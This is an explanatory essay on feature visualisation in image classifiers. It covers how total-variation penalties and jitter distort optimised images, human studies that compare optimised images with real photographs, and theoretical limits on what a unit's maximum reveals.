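Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether their penalties made reconstructions statistically closer to photographs. They reconstructed 100 ImageNet photographs from the layers of AlexNet at several penalty strengths and made a histogram of the local steepness in every image. They then compared each reconstruction with its original using histogram intersection, which adds up the smaller of the two values in every bin. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical histograms.

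Weak penalties gave the best match for the early layers, and stronger ones were clearly better for the middle layers. In the deepest layers, penalty strength made little difference.

The early layers provide little evidence about naturalness because they record a photograph almost completely, so a search with weak penalties recovers the photograph, along with its histogram. The middle layers provide better evidence for the penalties. They leave more of the fine detail undetermined, and the penalties fill it in more realistically than a search with almost no penalties does.

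The small differences in the deepest layers are harder to explain, because the penalties change the look of the picture most there. The measure itself may be responsible. Suppose 70% of the differences in a photograph are small, 20% medium and 10% large. A noisy reconstruction might have 50%, 40% and 10%, and an over-smoothed one 90%, 10% and 0%. Both would score 0.8 despite looking very different. Mahendran and Vedaldi did not report whether errors of this kind cancelled out in their data. They concluded that the deepest layers are better judged by how easily people can interpret the pictures.

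Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the penalty stands in well for natural images. The penalty acts directly on the differences that the histogram counts, so the test checks only what the penalty already controls. A histogram also discards position, so a picture of scrambled body parts can have the same histogram as a picture of a whole animal. The test covered only inversion, so it gives no direct evidence about pictures made by activation maximisation.

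### Scrambled and repeated parts

Pictures for class scores often contain recognisable pieces of the right object in the wrong arrangement. Mahendran and Vedaldi made pictures for classes such as "black swan", "goose" and "cheeseburger" in three networks. They could easily identify several parts of each object, or even several whole objects, but the pictures were fragmented and scrambled.

Inversion gives similar results. Inverting a late layer of VGG-VD-16 for photographs of a spoonbill and a monkey produced several copies of the animal or its parts at different positions and sizes. One reconstruction of the monkey had an eye about 20% larger than in the photograph. Reconstructions of an abstract painting had coloured patches about 70% larger than in the original. Reconstructions from a somewhat earlier layer kept the painting's texture, but the number, position and colour of the patches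 changed every time.

Neither total variation nor jitter discourages images with parts in the wrong places. Moving an eye to another part of the same flat background doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the total-variation penalty stays the same.

Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the networks are highly invariant to changes in pose and to objects being partly hidden. This conclusion is sound for inversion, because the layer represents the scrambled picture and the photograph in nearly the same way. Activation maximisation supports a weaker conclusion, that a scrambled picture can activate the unit strongly. It does not show that the unit would respond any less to a coherent picture with the same parts.

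Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the search itself contributes to the scrambling. The gradient for "ostrich" both strengthens the ostriches already in the picture and starts new ones elsewhere, and the program cannot separate the two effects. A class can also have several typical appearances, so one area may become a close-up of a head while another becomes a distant flock.

They also ran searches that started from real photographs, with total variation and jitter switched on. The search strayed from these photographs, though it should have stayed close if the regularisers kept it among natural images. Starting from photographs of ostriches, it redrew the birds completely and produced more than one each time. Maximising "fishing reel" from a photograph of a fish on grass added more fish instead of a reel. A cut-open pepper became a whole one with inconsistent colours.

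### Unnatural colours

As a prior, the penalty treats red, green and blue as independent, because it handles each separately. In photographs they mostly rise and fall together, because a change in lighting affects all of them. If each pair of colours has a correlation of 0.9, for example, changes in brightness, which affect all three equally, have 28 times the variance of changes in hue. Under the penalty the two have equal variance, so a random image drawn from its distribution looks like a cloud of many colours.

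*Feature Visualization* corrects for this by measuring the correlation between colours in the training photographs and building it into the search. The pixel-range penalty does not help much because, according to Nguyen and colleagues, it suppresses extreme values but does not make the overall mix of colours more realistic. They also noticed that with earlier methods, the background colour rarely changed from one class to the next.

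The network also affects the colours. In VGG-VD-16, Mahendran and Vedaldi found unusually saturated colours for units in the convolutional layers but washed-out colours for class scores. They attributed both to the lack of normalisation layers. One cause could have opposite effects in different layers, but they did not test this explanation by adding normalisation to the network.

### Where do the green regions come from?

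Some of the inversions have large green areas, particularly those from the last layers of VGG-VD-16. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that these areas are probably a property of the network and not of the prior, because the prior only encourages smoothness and applies equally to all the colour channels.

This argument is convincing for hue. Swapping the red and green values throughout an image leaves both penalties unchanged, so they penalise red and green equally. The pixel-range penalty does pull colours towards the training average, but for ImageNet that average is close to grey. The pixel-range penalty in their 2014 paper was less neutral, though it also treated red and green alike. It was nine times as large for a colour change in one channel as for a change of the same overall size spread equally across all three.

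The argument does not explain why the green areas are so large. A prior that is neutral about hue can still make a faint, broad patch of colour much more prominent. Suppose the network's gradient contains a green wave 100 pixels long with a strength of 1, and a fine pattern that alternates at every pixel with a strength of 100. The quadratic penalty divides each strength by the pattern's weight, which is about 0.0039 for the wave and 4 for the fine pattern, giving about 253 and 25. The green therefore goes from a hundredth of the fine pattern's strength to ten times its strength. The penalty also spreads green into areas where the network's gradient is weak.

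The early layers of AlexNet have two separate groups of channels. When Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) reconstructed a photograph from each group alone, one group mainly gave gradual changes in colour and the other gave fine changes in brightness. This is evidence that networks can carry colour in broad patterns. In such a network, a smoothness penalty that treats all colours equally still favours information about colour over information about brightness.

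Mahendran and Vedaldi also report that as they gradually removed the prior, random fine patterns took over and meaningful content became harder to make out. A green area could still be present underneath the noise, so this does not settle the question. Averaging the picture over large blocks would remove most of the fine patterns and show whether the green area was there, but they do not report doing this.

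Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the starting image also matters. When they started from an average of similar photographs instead of random noise, the colours became much more realistic, and it was obvious when a scene was under water or beneath a blue sky. The network and the regularisers were the same, so they did not determine the background colours by themselves. However, these images visualised classes in a relative of AlexNet. In an inversion from VGG-VD-16, the target representation could hold more information about the background and leave less to the starting image. Most likely, the green hue comes from the network or from the photograph's representation, and the smoothness penalty spreads it over a much larger area.

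### Natural content that the penalty suppresses

A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels also penalises real detail. A line one pixel wide differs from its surroundings on both sides, so its penalty is twice that of a large object's edge with the same length and contrast. This puts whiskers, wires and distant branches at a disadvantage.

Fine texture has a much higher penalty than a plain shape. Under the quadratic form, a plain bright square 50 pixels wide on a dark background has a penalty of about 200, all of it from the outline. A checkerboard of single pixels with the same contrast and area has a penalty of about 5,000, because every pixel differs from all its neighbours. Grass, gravel and woven cloth are less extreme than a checkerboard, but the penalty discourages them for the same reason. Under true total variation, the checkerboard's penalty is still about 3,500.

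Mahendran and Vedaldi found a possible example of lost edges when they visualised object detectors based on histograms of oriented gradients. They compared their program with HOGgle, which builds its pictures from patterns learned from natural images. Their pictures had finer detail, for instance in a bicycle wheel, but HOGgle's had stronger and straighter edges, such as the roof of a car. They thought the difference might come from the priors, since a general preference for smoothness does not reflect the fact that man-made objects often have long straight edges. The two programs also solved different problems, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prior.

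### Two hypothetical units

The effect of each regulariser depends on what the unit responds to. For example, two units might each take a row of 100 pixels as input. One, the grating unit, adds up the pixels in even positions and subtracts those in odd positions, so it responds to stripes one pixel wide. The other, the bar unit, adds up pixels 49 to 52, so it responds to a bright bar four pixels wide in one fixed place.

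Both searches include a penalty of half the sum of the squared pixel values. With no other regulariser, each search returns the unit's own filter exactly. The table shows the results of adding one more regulariser at a time.

| Added regulariser | Picture for the grating unit | Picture for the bar unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stripes of strength 1 | Sharp bar of brightness 1 |
| Quadratic penalty, λ = 1 | Stripes of strength 0.11 | Blurred bar, 0.75 at its brightest |
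| True total variation, λ = 0.4 | Stripes of strength 0.2 | Sharp bar of brightness 0.8 |
| Jitter, 8 possible shifts | Blank | Faint band 11 pixels wide, 0.5 at its brightest |

Both penalties damage the grating much more than the bar. Under the quadratic penalty, the strength of the stripes is 1/(1 + 8λ), so they get fainter as λ grows but never disappear. Under true total variation, the strength is 1 − 2λ, so the stripes disappear when λ reaches 0.5. At that setting, the bar is still sharp and has a brightness of 0.75.

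Increasing the contrast before displaying the picture can make faint stripes visible, but it can't correct their strength relative to other patterns, and a real unit rarely responds to just one pattern. Suppose the grating unit also responds to a 100-pixel wave, with a fiftieth of the strength. Without a smoothness penalty, the broad wave is almost invisible. With the quadratic penalty at λ = 10, the wave is 1.5 times as strong as the stripes. Someone looking at the picture would wrongly conclude that the unit responds mainly to gentle shading.

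Jitter removes the grating for a different reason. Shifting the stripes by one pixel swaps light and dark, so the activation changes sign. Over an even number of equally likely shifts, the average activation is zero for every image, so the search has nothing to maximise. The bar remains because shifting it by a few pixels only spreads it out. But shifting it over 65 positions, the default in DeepDream, would turn it into a band 68 pixels wide with a brightness of only 0.06.

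The blank result depends on the grating unit responding to stripes in one exact position. The visual cortex contains simple cells, which behave like this, and complex cells, which respond to the same stripes wherever the light and dark bars fall. A complex version of the grating unit would take the absolute value of the sum. Its response would be the same after every shift, so jitter would leave the stripes at full strength. Jitter can therefore produce very different pictures for two units that detect the same pattern, if only one of them is sensitive to the pattern's position.

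### Real units that depend on position

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues found both types of unit in VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and called them texture detectors and shape detectors. One texture detector responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, whatever the grid's orientation and wherever its lines fell. One shape detector responded to a circular shape, but only in the lower half of the image area that could affect it.

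To measure how much a unit's activation depends on position, they built an image twice as wide as the area the unit sees and maximised the unit's average activation over every possible crop. This is similar to jitter with a very wide range of shifts. They then divided this average by the activation from images made for the unit at a single position. Texture detectors kept most of their activation, but shape detectors lost much of theirs, because no image can have the right shape in the right place in every crop.

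One shape detector responded to a circular pattern in the top right, with rays pointing towards the bottom left. Maximising over all the crops gave only a field of slanted edges. A viewer could not tell from that picture that the circular pattern was missing, since an early unit could plausibly detect a field of edges.

Cadena and colleagues point out that visualising a whole channel on a large image has a similar effect, because the channel contains the same detector at every position. The problem therefore also affects researchers who use no jitter. For a single neuron, the problem depends on the range of shifts. In the corresponding layer of VGG-VD-16, each neuron's receptive field is 24 pixels wide and the stride is 4. The quarter-stride rule allows no shift there, so it does no harm. The two shifts in the recipe from *Feature Visualization* can add up to 24 pixels, which could move the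 pattern entirely out of the receptive field.

This matters more often in some networks than in others. In ResNet-50, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Cadena and colleagues found far fewer early units that were insensitive to position. In VGG-19, the later layers they examined tended to be more sensitive to position than the earlier ones. A wide range of shifts that suits one layer may hide the preferred shape of many units in another.

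### Patterns that people cannot see

All these examples rest on the assumption that noise in a visualisation is an error. *Feature Visualization* describes the high-frequency patterns as a kind of cheating, because they activate neurons in ways "that don't occur in real life". But a pattern that looks like noise to a person can still be present in ordinary photographs, where a network may have learned to use it.

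Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave evidence for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They changed each training image very slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different class, then labelled the image with that new class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, such as dogs labelled as cats. They then trained a new network on these images alone, and it classified ordinary, correctly labelled images far more accurately than guessing would.

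The visible objects did not match their labels, so the new network must have learned the right classes from the slight changes. These changes therefore contained patterns that also help to identify classes in ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, which are useful for prediction but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. The experiment does not show that every adversarial change contains useful patterns, and it used whole classifiers, not single units in the middle of a network.

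If a unit uses patterns of this kind, a regulariser that removes everything resembling noise also removes part of what the unit responds to. The picture becomes easier to understand partly because it omits patterns that people cannot interpret. Total variation and jitter also do not target these patterns precisely, because a non-robust feature need not be fine-grained or tied to the network's grid. Some such features may survive both methods while harmless detail disappears.

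Mahendran and Vedaldi reply that the aim is to explain how networks behave on natural images. This is a good reply for many of the patterns in a free search. No photograph contains a full-contrast checkerboard of the kind a network's strides produce, and a unit's response to one has little bearing on how the unit usually behaves. But the reply does not cover patterns that occur in photographs at low strength, which an explanation of behaviour on natural images should include.

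Suppose a unit adds a broad pattern, with a weight of 1, to a fine pattern, with a weight of 10. Across natural photographs, the strength of the broad pattern has a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels and that of the fine pattern has a standard deviation of 0.5, so their contributions to the activation have standard deviations of 10 and 5. If the two patterns vary independently, the fine one accounts for 25/125, or 20%, of the variance in the unit's response to photographs, even though its weight is ten times as large.

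A search that penalises only the size of pixel values makes the fine pattern ten times as strong as the broad one. The picture looks like noise and greatly exaggerates the fine pattern's importance. An exactly correct Gaussian prior would penalise a pattern less the more it varies in photographs. The broad pattern would then have a strength proportional to 1 × 10² = 100, and the fine pattern 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. The fine pattern would still supply 20% of the activation, but hardly anyone would notice it at a fortieth of the broad pattern's strength.

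A better prior would therefore correct the exaggeration without making the fine pattern visible. The reply justifies removing most of the noise, but not the conclusion that a unit ignores whatever is missing from the cleaned-up picture. Testing that conclusion requires real photographs. A researcher could smooth them and measure how much the unit's responses change. If the unit still ranks the photographs in nearly the same order, fine patterns matter little to it. A large change is harder to interpret, because smoothing also removes visible edges and textures.

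## Do the resulting images tell people what a unit responds to?

People who study optimised images predict a unit's responses better than people who see no images, but in studies from 2020 to 2023, photographs that strongly activate the unit helped at least as much, and often more. The optimised images in those studies came from the method in *Feature Visualization*, which includes jitter but no total-variation penalty, so the results are only indirect evidence about total variation.

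### The argument for optimised images

*Feature Visualization* mainly argues that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what accompanies the cause. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show whole birds, while an optimised picture could show feathers alone.

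Optimisation is also more flexible than a fixed collection of photographs. For example, a researcher can use it to explore how an image would have to change for a second unit to respond too.

A single optimised image can mislead. *Feature Visualization* describes a GoogLeNet channel whose image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better explanation. The photographs that activated the channel supported this, as they included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and cars, which no single description covers well.

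The argument also assumes that everything in the picture is there because of the unit, but regularisers weaken this assumption. Even a faithful picture is of little use if people misinterpret it, so several groups have tested what people learn from these images.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, participants saw one photograph that activated the channel strongly and another that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Most trials also included reference images, typically nine that maximised the channel's activation and nine that minimised it. These were either optimised images or photographs from the two ends of the channel's range. Guessing would be correct 50%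 of the time.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident.

The second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and covered 80 channels. Borowski and colleagues varied the number of reference images and whether participants saw minimising images as well as maximising ones.

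| Experiment and references | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine maximising and nine minimising | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine maximising and nine minimising | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one maximising | About 65% | 73% |

The score for photographs hardly changed between the two experiments, but the score for optimised images fell by ten percentage points. The 82% may therefore depend on the particular channels and participants. Going from one reference to eighteen raised accuracy by 18 points with photographs but only by about 7 with optimised images.

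Experience made no significant difference to the scores, so a lack of training does not explain why they were low. It also made little difference whether the channels were chosen at random or picked because their visualisations looked easy to interpret. Participants also rated, from −100 to 100, how intuitively the optimised images explained a set of strongly activating photographs. Their ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral.

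### Two possible advantages for photographs

The task rewards correct predictions, even if they rest on the wrong explanation. Suppose a unit responds to feathers, the nine reference photographs show birds, and the choice is between a parrot and a lorry. A participant who thinks the unit responds to beaks would still pick the parrot. An optimised picture of feathers alone might explain the unit better but give participants fewer clues for choosing.

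Borowski and colleagues considered the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. They replied that the purpose of such explanations is to understand how units behave on natural images. This is a good defence of the task as a test of prediction. However, the argument for optimised images is that they show what causes a unit to respond, and the task does not separate those causes from features that usually appear with them.

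The minimising references give participants another shortcut. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated a version of the task with photographs but replaced the maximising references with uninformative ones from the middle of the unit's range. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, but participants reached 60.0% for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still use the minimising references to work out what the unit did not respond to and choose the other photograph.

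Elimination may be easier with photographs than with optimised minimising images, which could explain part of the gap that Borowski and colleagues found. It cannot explain the whole gap, because photographs also did better when participants saw a single maximising image and no minimising ones.

### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task closer to the claim about causes. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel. On one copy, they placed a square patch where it reduced the activation most, and on the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly.

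If optimised images show what makes a unit respond, they should help people with this task. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should expect a patch over the eyes to change the response more than a patch over the grass. Both copies come from the same photograph, so people can't choose between them just by recognising a typical scene.

Five groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference:

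| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Even without references, participants could do better than chance by choosing the copy that left the main object most visible. Always doing so would have given 63% correct answers, only about four points below what participants achieved with optimised images.

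Inattention probably doesn't explain the crowd workers' low scores. Two researchers who had designed the task also took the test under all five conditions and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

Photographs no longer outperformed optimised images in this task, which is consistent with part of their earlier advantage coming from typical scenes and backgrounds. But if optimised images were much better at isolating causes, they should have outperformed photographs, and they did not.

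The patches may have been too large to reveal such an advantage. Each was 90 pixels wide and covered about 16% of a 224 × 224 image. A patch that size can hide a dog's eyes along with much of its head, and then knowing that the unit responds only to the eyes doesn't help. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit the test's precision. They also tested only 18 channels, some much easier than others. Smaller patches and more channels would give a fairer test of the argument about causes.

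The result also does not extend to every kind of optimised image. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a similar occlusion study (2025) with 174 participants, who did significantly better with a newer method than with the 2017 recipe.

### Other networks and harder choices

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test in which people choose between two photographs to nine networks. They collected 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every network. People chose correctly less often with optimised images in every network for which the study tested both kinds of reference.

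They left out optimised images for vision transformers because they could not justify one step in the method of Ghiasi and colleagues. That step adds so much noise that they thought it amounted to a random search for activating images. Without that step, the images were unintelligible.

The low scores for optimised images did not come from weak activation. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the search until the images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. An image can therefore activate a unit very strongly and still give viewers little idea of what the unit responds to.

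For two of the networks, they also made the choice harder by taking the test photographs from slightly less extreme parts of the unit's range. In the first harder version, the strong photograph was at the 99th percentile, so only 1% of photographs activated the unit more, though that is still about 12,000 in a training set of 1.2 million. Accuracy fell close to chance with optimised references and also fell sharply with photographs as references, so people mostly learned about a unit's most extreme responses from both kinds of image.

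Optimised images were significantly more helpful for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version. This suggests that part of the problem is the network's sensitivity to patterns that people cannot see, which random transformations only partly suppress. Even for the resistant network, photographs were far more helpful than optimised images.

Some of the low scores may also come from using a recipe developed for GoogLeNet on other networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, report that the recipe fails on modern networks no matter how many transformations it includes. That mismatch cannot explain the results for GoogLeNet, where photographs were also more helpful.

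### Feeling confident and being right

A picture can make people feel they understand a unit without improving their predictions. In the 2023 experiments, Zimmermann and colleagues found that confident answers based on photographs were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost all the networks, but with optimised images this was true for at most two.

Colin and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a task that participants could not solve by elimination. They gave participants an optimised image made with a newer method, nine strongly activating photographs, and heat maps of where a feature responded in each photograph. In one experiment, participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In another, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

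Participants' average confidence was highest, at 3.68, for features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Yet they were worst at locating these features, scoring 71, compared with 86 for a transformer of the same size trained with labels and 50 for guessing. Participants saw all three aids together, so the experiment does not show how much the optimised image contributed to their confidence or their mistakes.

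In one part of the user study for *VITAL* (2025), a newer visualisation method, participants rated how well pictures reflected a given word. Such ratings measure whether a picture is recognisable, but not whether it helps anyone predict what the unit will do.

### Comparing activity inside the network

An optimised image could be hard to use because people misread it, or because it activates the unit in a different way from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility without human participants. They used the method from *Feature Visualization* to make images for the class scores of GoogLeNet (Inception-V1). They chose class scores because each has a known correct answer, such as cats for the "cat" output.

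They then compared the activity that these pictures and real photographs caused in each layer. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two images rank the activations in a layer in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. To make the layers comparable, they rescaled it:

score = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

Here r_picture is the average correlation between a class's optimised pictures and its photographs, r_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.32, 0.40 and 0.30, for example, the score would be 0.2. The score is 1 if the pictures resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

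The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Where it was close to 0, the activity caused by a picture for "cat" was about as different from the activity caused by photographs of cats as the activity caused by photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas was. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture of a cat can have unusual colours or textures. But the score was also low in middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, according to *Feature Visualization*.

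Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence that the activity differs is strong, but a score of 0 does not prove that a picture shares nothing specific with its class. All photographs share some properties, such as natural lighting and texture, which raises r_different. An optimised "cat" picture may score 0 because the similarity it loses by lacking those properties roughly cancels the similarity it gains from real features of a cat. Comparing the picture with photographs of other classes too would help to separate the two effects.

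A perfect score may not be the right target either. Photographs of the same class often share a background, such as water behind fish, which makes the activity they produce more similar. Optimised images are supposed to leave out such backgrounds if the unit does not respond to them, so one that did this perfectly could still score below 1.

An image can have low total variation and still activate the target unit when jittered, while causing unusual activity in all the layers before that unit. Neither total variation nor jitter directly addresses this difference from the activity that natural images cause.

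Geirhos and colleagues also show that whoever controls a model can alter its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on ordinary photographs practically unchanged.

### Why a maximum does not determine the other values

Even a perfect search finds only a function's highest point, which many other functions share. Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for image x, with pixel values and activations between 0 and 1. Suppose a viewer knows the unit's highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and the images that produce them. The viewer may use any rule to predict f(x) for other images.

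Always guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, gives an error of at most half the range between f_min and f_max. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for a general neural network, because for any rule there is another network with the same two extreme images and values for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. A second theorem shows that the viewer cannot even reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

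Two units that each respond to the brightness of a single pixel illustrate the problem. Both have activation 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when it is white. The first rises slowly to 0.1 at brightness 0.9, then steeply to 1. The second rises steeply to 0.9 at brightness 0.1, then slowly to 1. At medium brightness, the first has an activation of about 0.06 and the second about 0.94. A prediction based only on the extremes would be the same for both units, so it would be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of them.

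The theorem also covers networks trained to fit data. Knowing more about the unit helps only if that knowledge is very specific:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | What the two extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is part of a neural network | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| Its activation never falls as pixels get brighter | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No reliable prediction |
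| Its activation changes slowly, with a known speed limit | Whether a value is closer to the maximum or minimum, if the limit is low enough |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Every value exactly |
| Its activation is constant | Every value exactly |

A low limit on how quickly a unit's activation can change as the image changes helps because images close to the maximum must then also have high activations. Ordinary networks do not have a low limit, since an invisible change to a photograph can alter their output drastically. Training against adversarial examples makes a network less sensitive to such changes, which may be one reason why optimised images were more helpful for the ResNet-50 trained this way. However, this training does not guarantee a low limit for every possible image.

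### Regularisers and the theorem

The row for a weighted sum of several pixels may seem surprising, because activation maximisation with a size penalty returns such a unit's own filter. The theorem assumes no such penalty and only limits pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. For example, a unit that computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and one that computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. But when only the first pixel is white, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

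With a penalty of half the sum of the squared pixel values, the search instead returns (0.9, 0.1) for the first unit and (0.1, 0.9) for the second. A viewer who knows that each unit is a weighted sum can now tell them apart. Adding other regularisers can hide the difference again:

| Added regulariser | Picture for the first unit | Picture for the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
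| Quadratic penalty, λ = 1 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| True total variation, λ = 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Jitter that swaps the pixels half the time | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The quadratic penalty makes the difference fainter, while true total variation and jitter remove it. The choice of regulariser therefore matters when a viewer already knows that a unit has a simple form.

For a general unit, no regulariser removes the basic limitation. Suppose a search with total variation has found the best picture for a unit, and someone then changes the unit so that it no longer responds to any photograph of a dog. Unless the picture is such a photograph, it remains the best solution, because lowering the activation for other images cannot make any of them score higher. The same is true with jitter, provided the change does not affect the shifted copies of the picture. The original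 and changed units therefore have the same visualisation, even though they respond very differently to photographs of dogs.

People face a similar difficulty with photographs. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) describes an experiment in which 48 participants saw the photographs that activated a unit most and could not easily tell from these which photograph inhibited it most.

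The theorem is about the worst case. It requires a good prediction for every possible image, including static, even if the unit is the hardest to predict of all those that fit the visualisation. Real units are usually more predictable than that; otherwise people could not have reached 82% in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. The theorem therefore does not show that optimised images are useless, but it means that each interpretation needs a separate test.

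### What ordinary photographs add

The theorem assumes that the viewer sees only the two extreme images and their values, so it does not cover someone who also sees ordinary photographs with their activations, each of which reveals another value of the function. Such a viewer can also test an interpretation. For example, someone who thinks a unit responds to fur could predict its activation for 1,000 randomly chosen photographs and check the predictions against the real values. If 900 are accurate, a similar share should be accurate for other photographs from the same source, however complicated the unit is. The result would not carry over to very different images.

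Looking only at the photographs that activate a unit most strongly gives almost the same limited view as an optimised image. *Feature Visualization* recommends looking across the whole range of activations, where a viewer can also find photographs that the unit should respond to but does not, which can show that an interpretation is wrong.

Studies have not yet shown that people benefit from seeing photographs and optimised images together. In the 2021 occlusion task, participants who saw five photographs and four optimised images did no better than those who saw only one kind. However, Zimmermann and colleagues chose only strongly activating photographs, so they did not test whether adding photographs that produce weak and medium responses would help.

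Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore ideas about a unit rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs. The dog-fur example followed this pattern, with an interpretation drawn from the visualisations and then checked against photographs.

### What the experiments imply about jitter and total variation

The three human studies from 2020 to 2023 tested jitter only as part of the *Feature Visualization* recipe, along with rotation, rescaling and the Fourier parameterisation. None of them removed jitter alone, so the pictures might have been even less helpful without it, or more helpful with a narrower range of shifts.

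When participants saw nine optimised images, the search also included the term that rewards differences between them. This term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and might have confused some participants. It cannot be the only reason photographs did better, because they still led by about eight points when Borowski and colleagues showed a single image optimised without the term.

All three studies also visualised whole channels, which usually tolerate shifts well. The results may therefore overstate how well jitter works for single neurons that respond only in one position.

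The evidence about total variation is weaker still. The Fourier parameterisation used in the experiments also discourages fine patterns, so the results do show that discouraging them is not enough to make optimised images more useful than photographs. But a total-variation penalty changes edges, colours and textures differently, so its images could help people more or less than the ones tested. Mahendran and Vedaldi's study with 13 participants does not settle this, because it measured legibility, not how well people predict a unit's response.

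A direct test would give the same prediction task to five groups. Four would see optimised images, one group each for images made with neither regulariser, total variation only, jitter only, and both. The fifth would see photographs. Repeating the test for channels and for single neurons would show whether the benefit of jitter depends on how closely a unit is tied to one position.

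## What do stronger or different image priors change?

Stronger priors make the pictures look more like photographs and easier for people to describe. They can also add things that usually appear alongside whatever activates the unit, even if the unit does not respond to them. Several newer methods replace the total-variation penalty with information from real photographs, but most still randomly shift or crop the image while optimising it.

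### From free search to real photographs

*Feature Visualization* orders the methods by how strongly they restrict the image:

1. Free search, which ends in noise.
2. Penalties on high frequencies, such as total variation and blurring.
3. Transformation robustness, such as jitter.
4. Learned priors, which use a model of real images to restrict the search.
5. Dataset examples, which are real photographs.

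Methods further down the list produce images that are more realistic and more relevant to how people use the network. These images are also more likely to mislead, because they may contain things that merely occur alongside the cause of the response.

A stronger prior can add features to the image that the unit doesn't respond to. Suppose a unit responds only to beaks, so its activation equals b, the amount of beak in the image. In photographs, b and the amount of grass, g, vary equally widely and have a correlation of 0.8. Maximising the activation minus a plain size penalty of (b² + g²)/2 gives b = 1 and g = 0. An exact Gaussian prior for these photographs also penalises unusual combinations, such as a beak without grass, and using it instead gives b = 1 and g = 0.8.

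The prior is correct, because photographs with beaks tend to contain that much grass. But a viewer can't tell from the picture that the unit ignores grass. Total variation has the same effect on a much smaller scale. It brightens the pixels next to one the unit responds to, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar.

### Doing without a penalty weight

Plug-In Inversion takes no information from photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues designed it so that users would not have to choose a new total-variation weight for every network. They illustrate the problem with the "ATM" class of a ResNet-50, where a low weight gave noisy pictures and a high weight gave blurry ones.

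Ghiasi and colleagues' remedy, ColorShift, randomly changes the contrast and brightness of each colour channel during the search. The contrast factor lies between about 0.37 and 2.7. With ColorShift, the pictures barely depended on the total-variation weight, and the search worked even without the penalty. They suggest that the odd colours prevent the search from reaching a high score through natural colours and textures alone, so it has to produce meaningful content.

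The full method, which also includes jitter, starts with a small, low-resolution patch that grows over seven stages of 400 steps each. An enlarged patch has no fine detail at first, so the broad layout develops before the texture. The method therefore still favours broad patterns, but through the order of the stages instead of a penalty.

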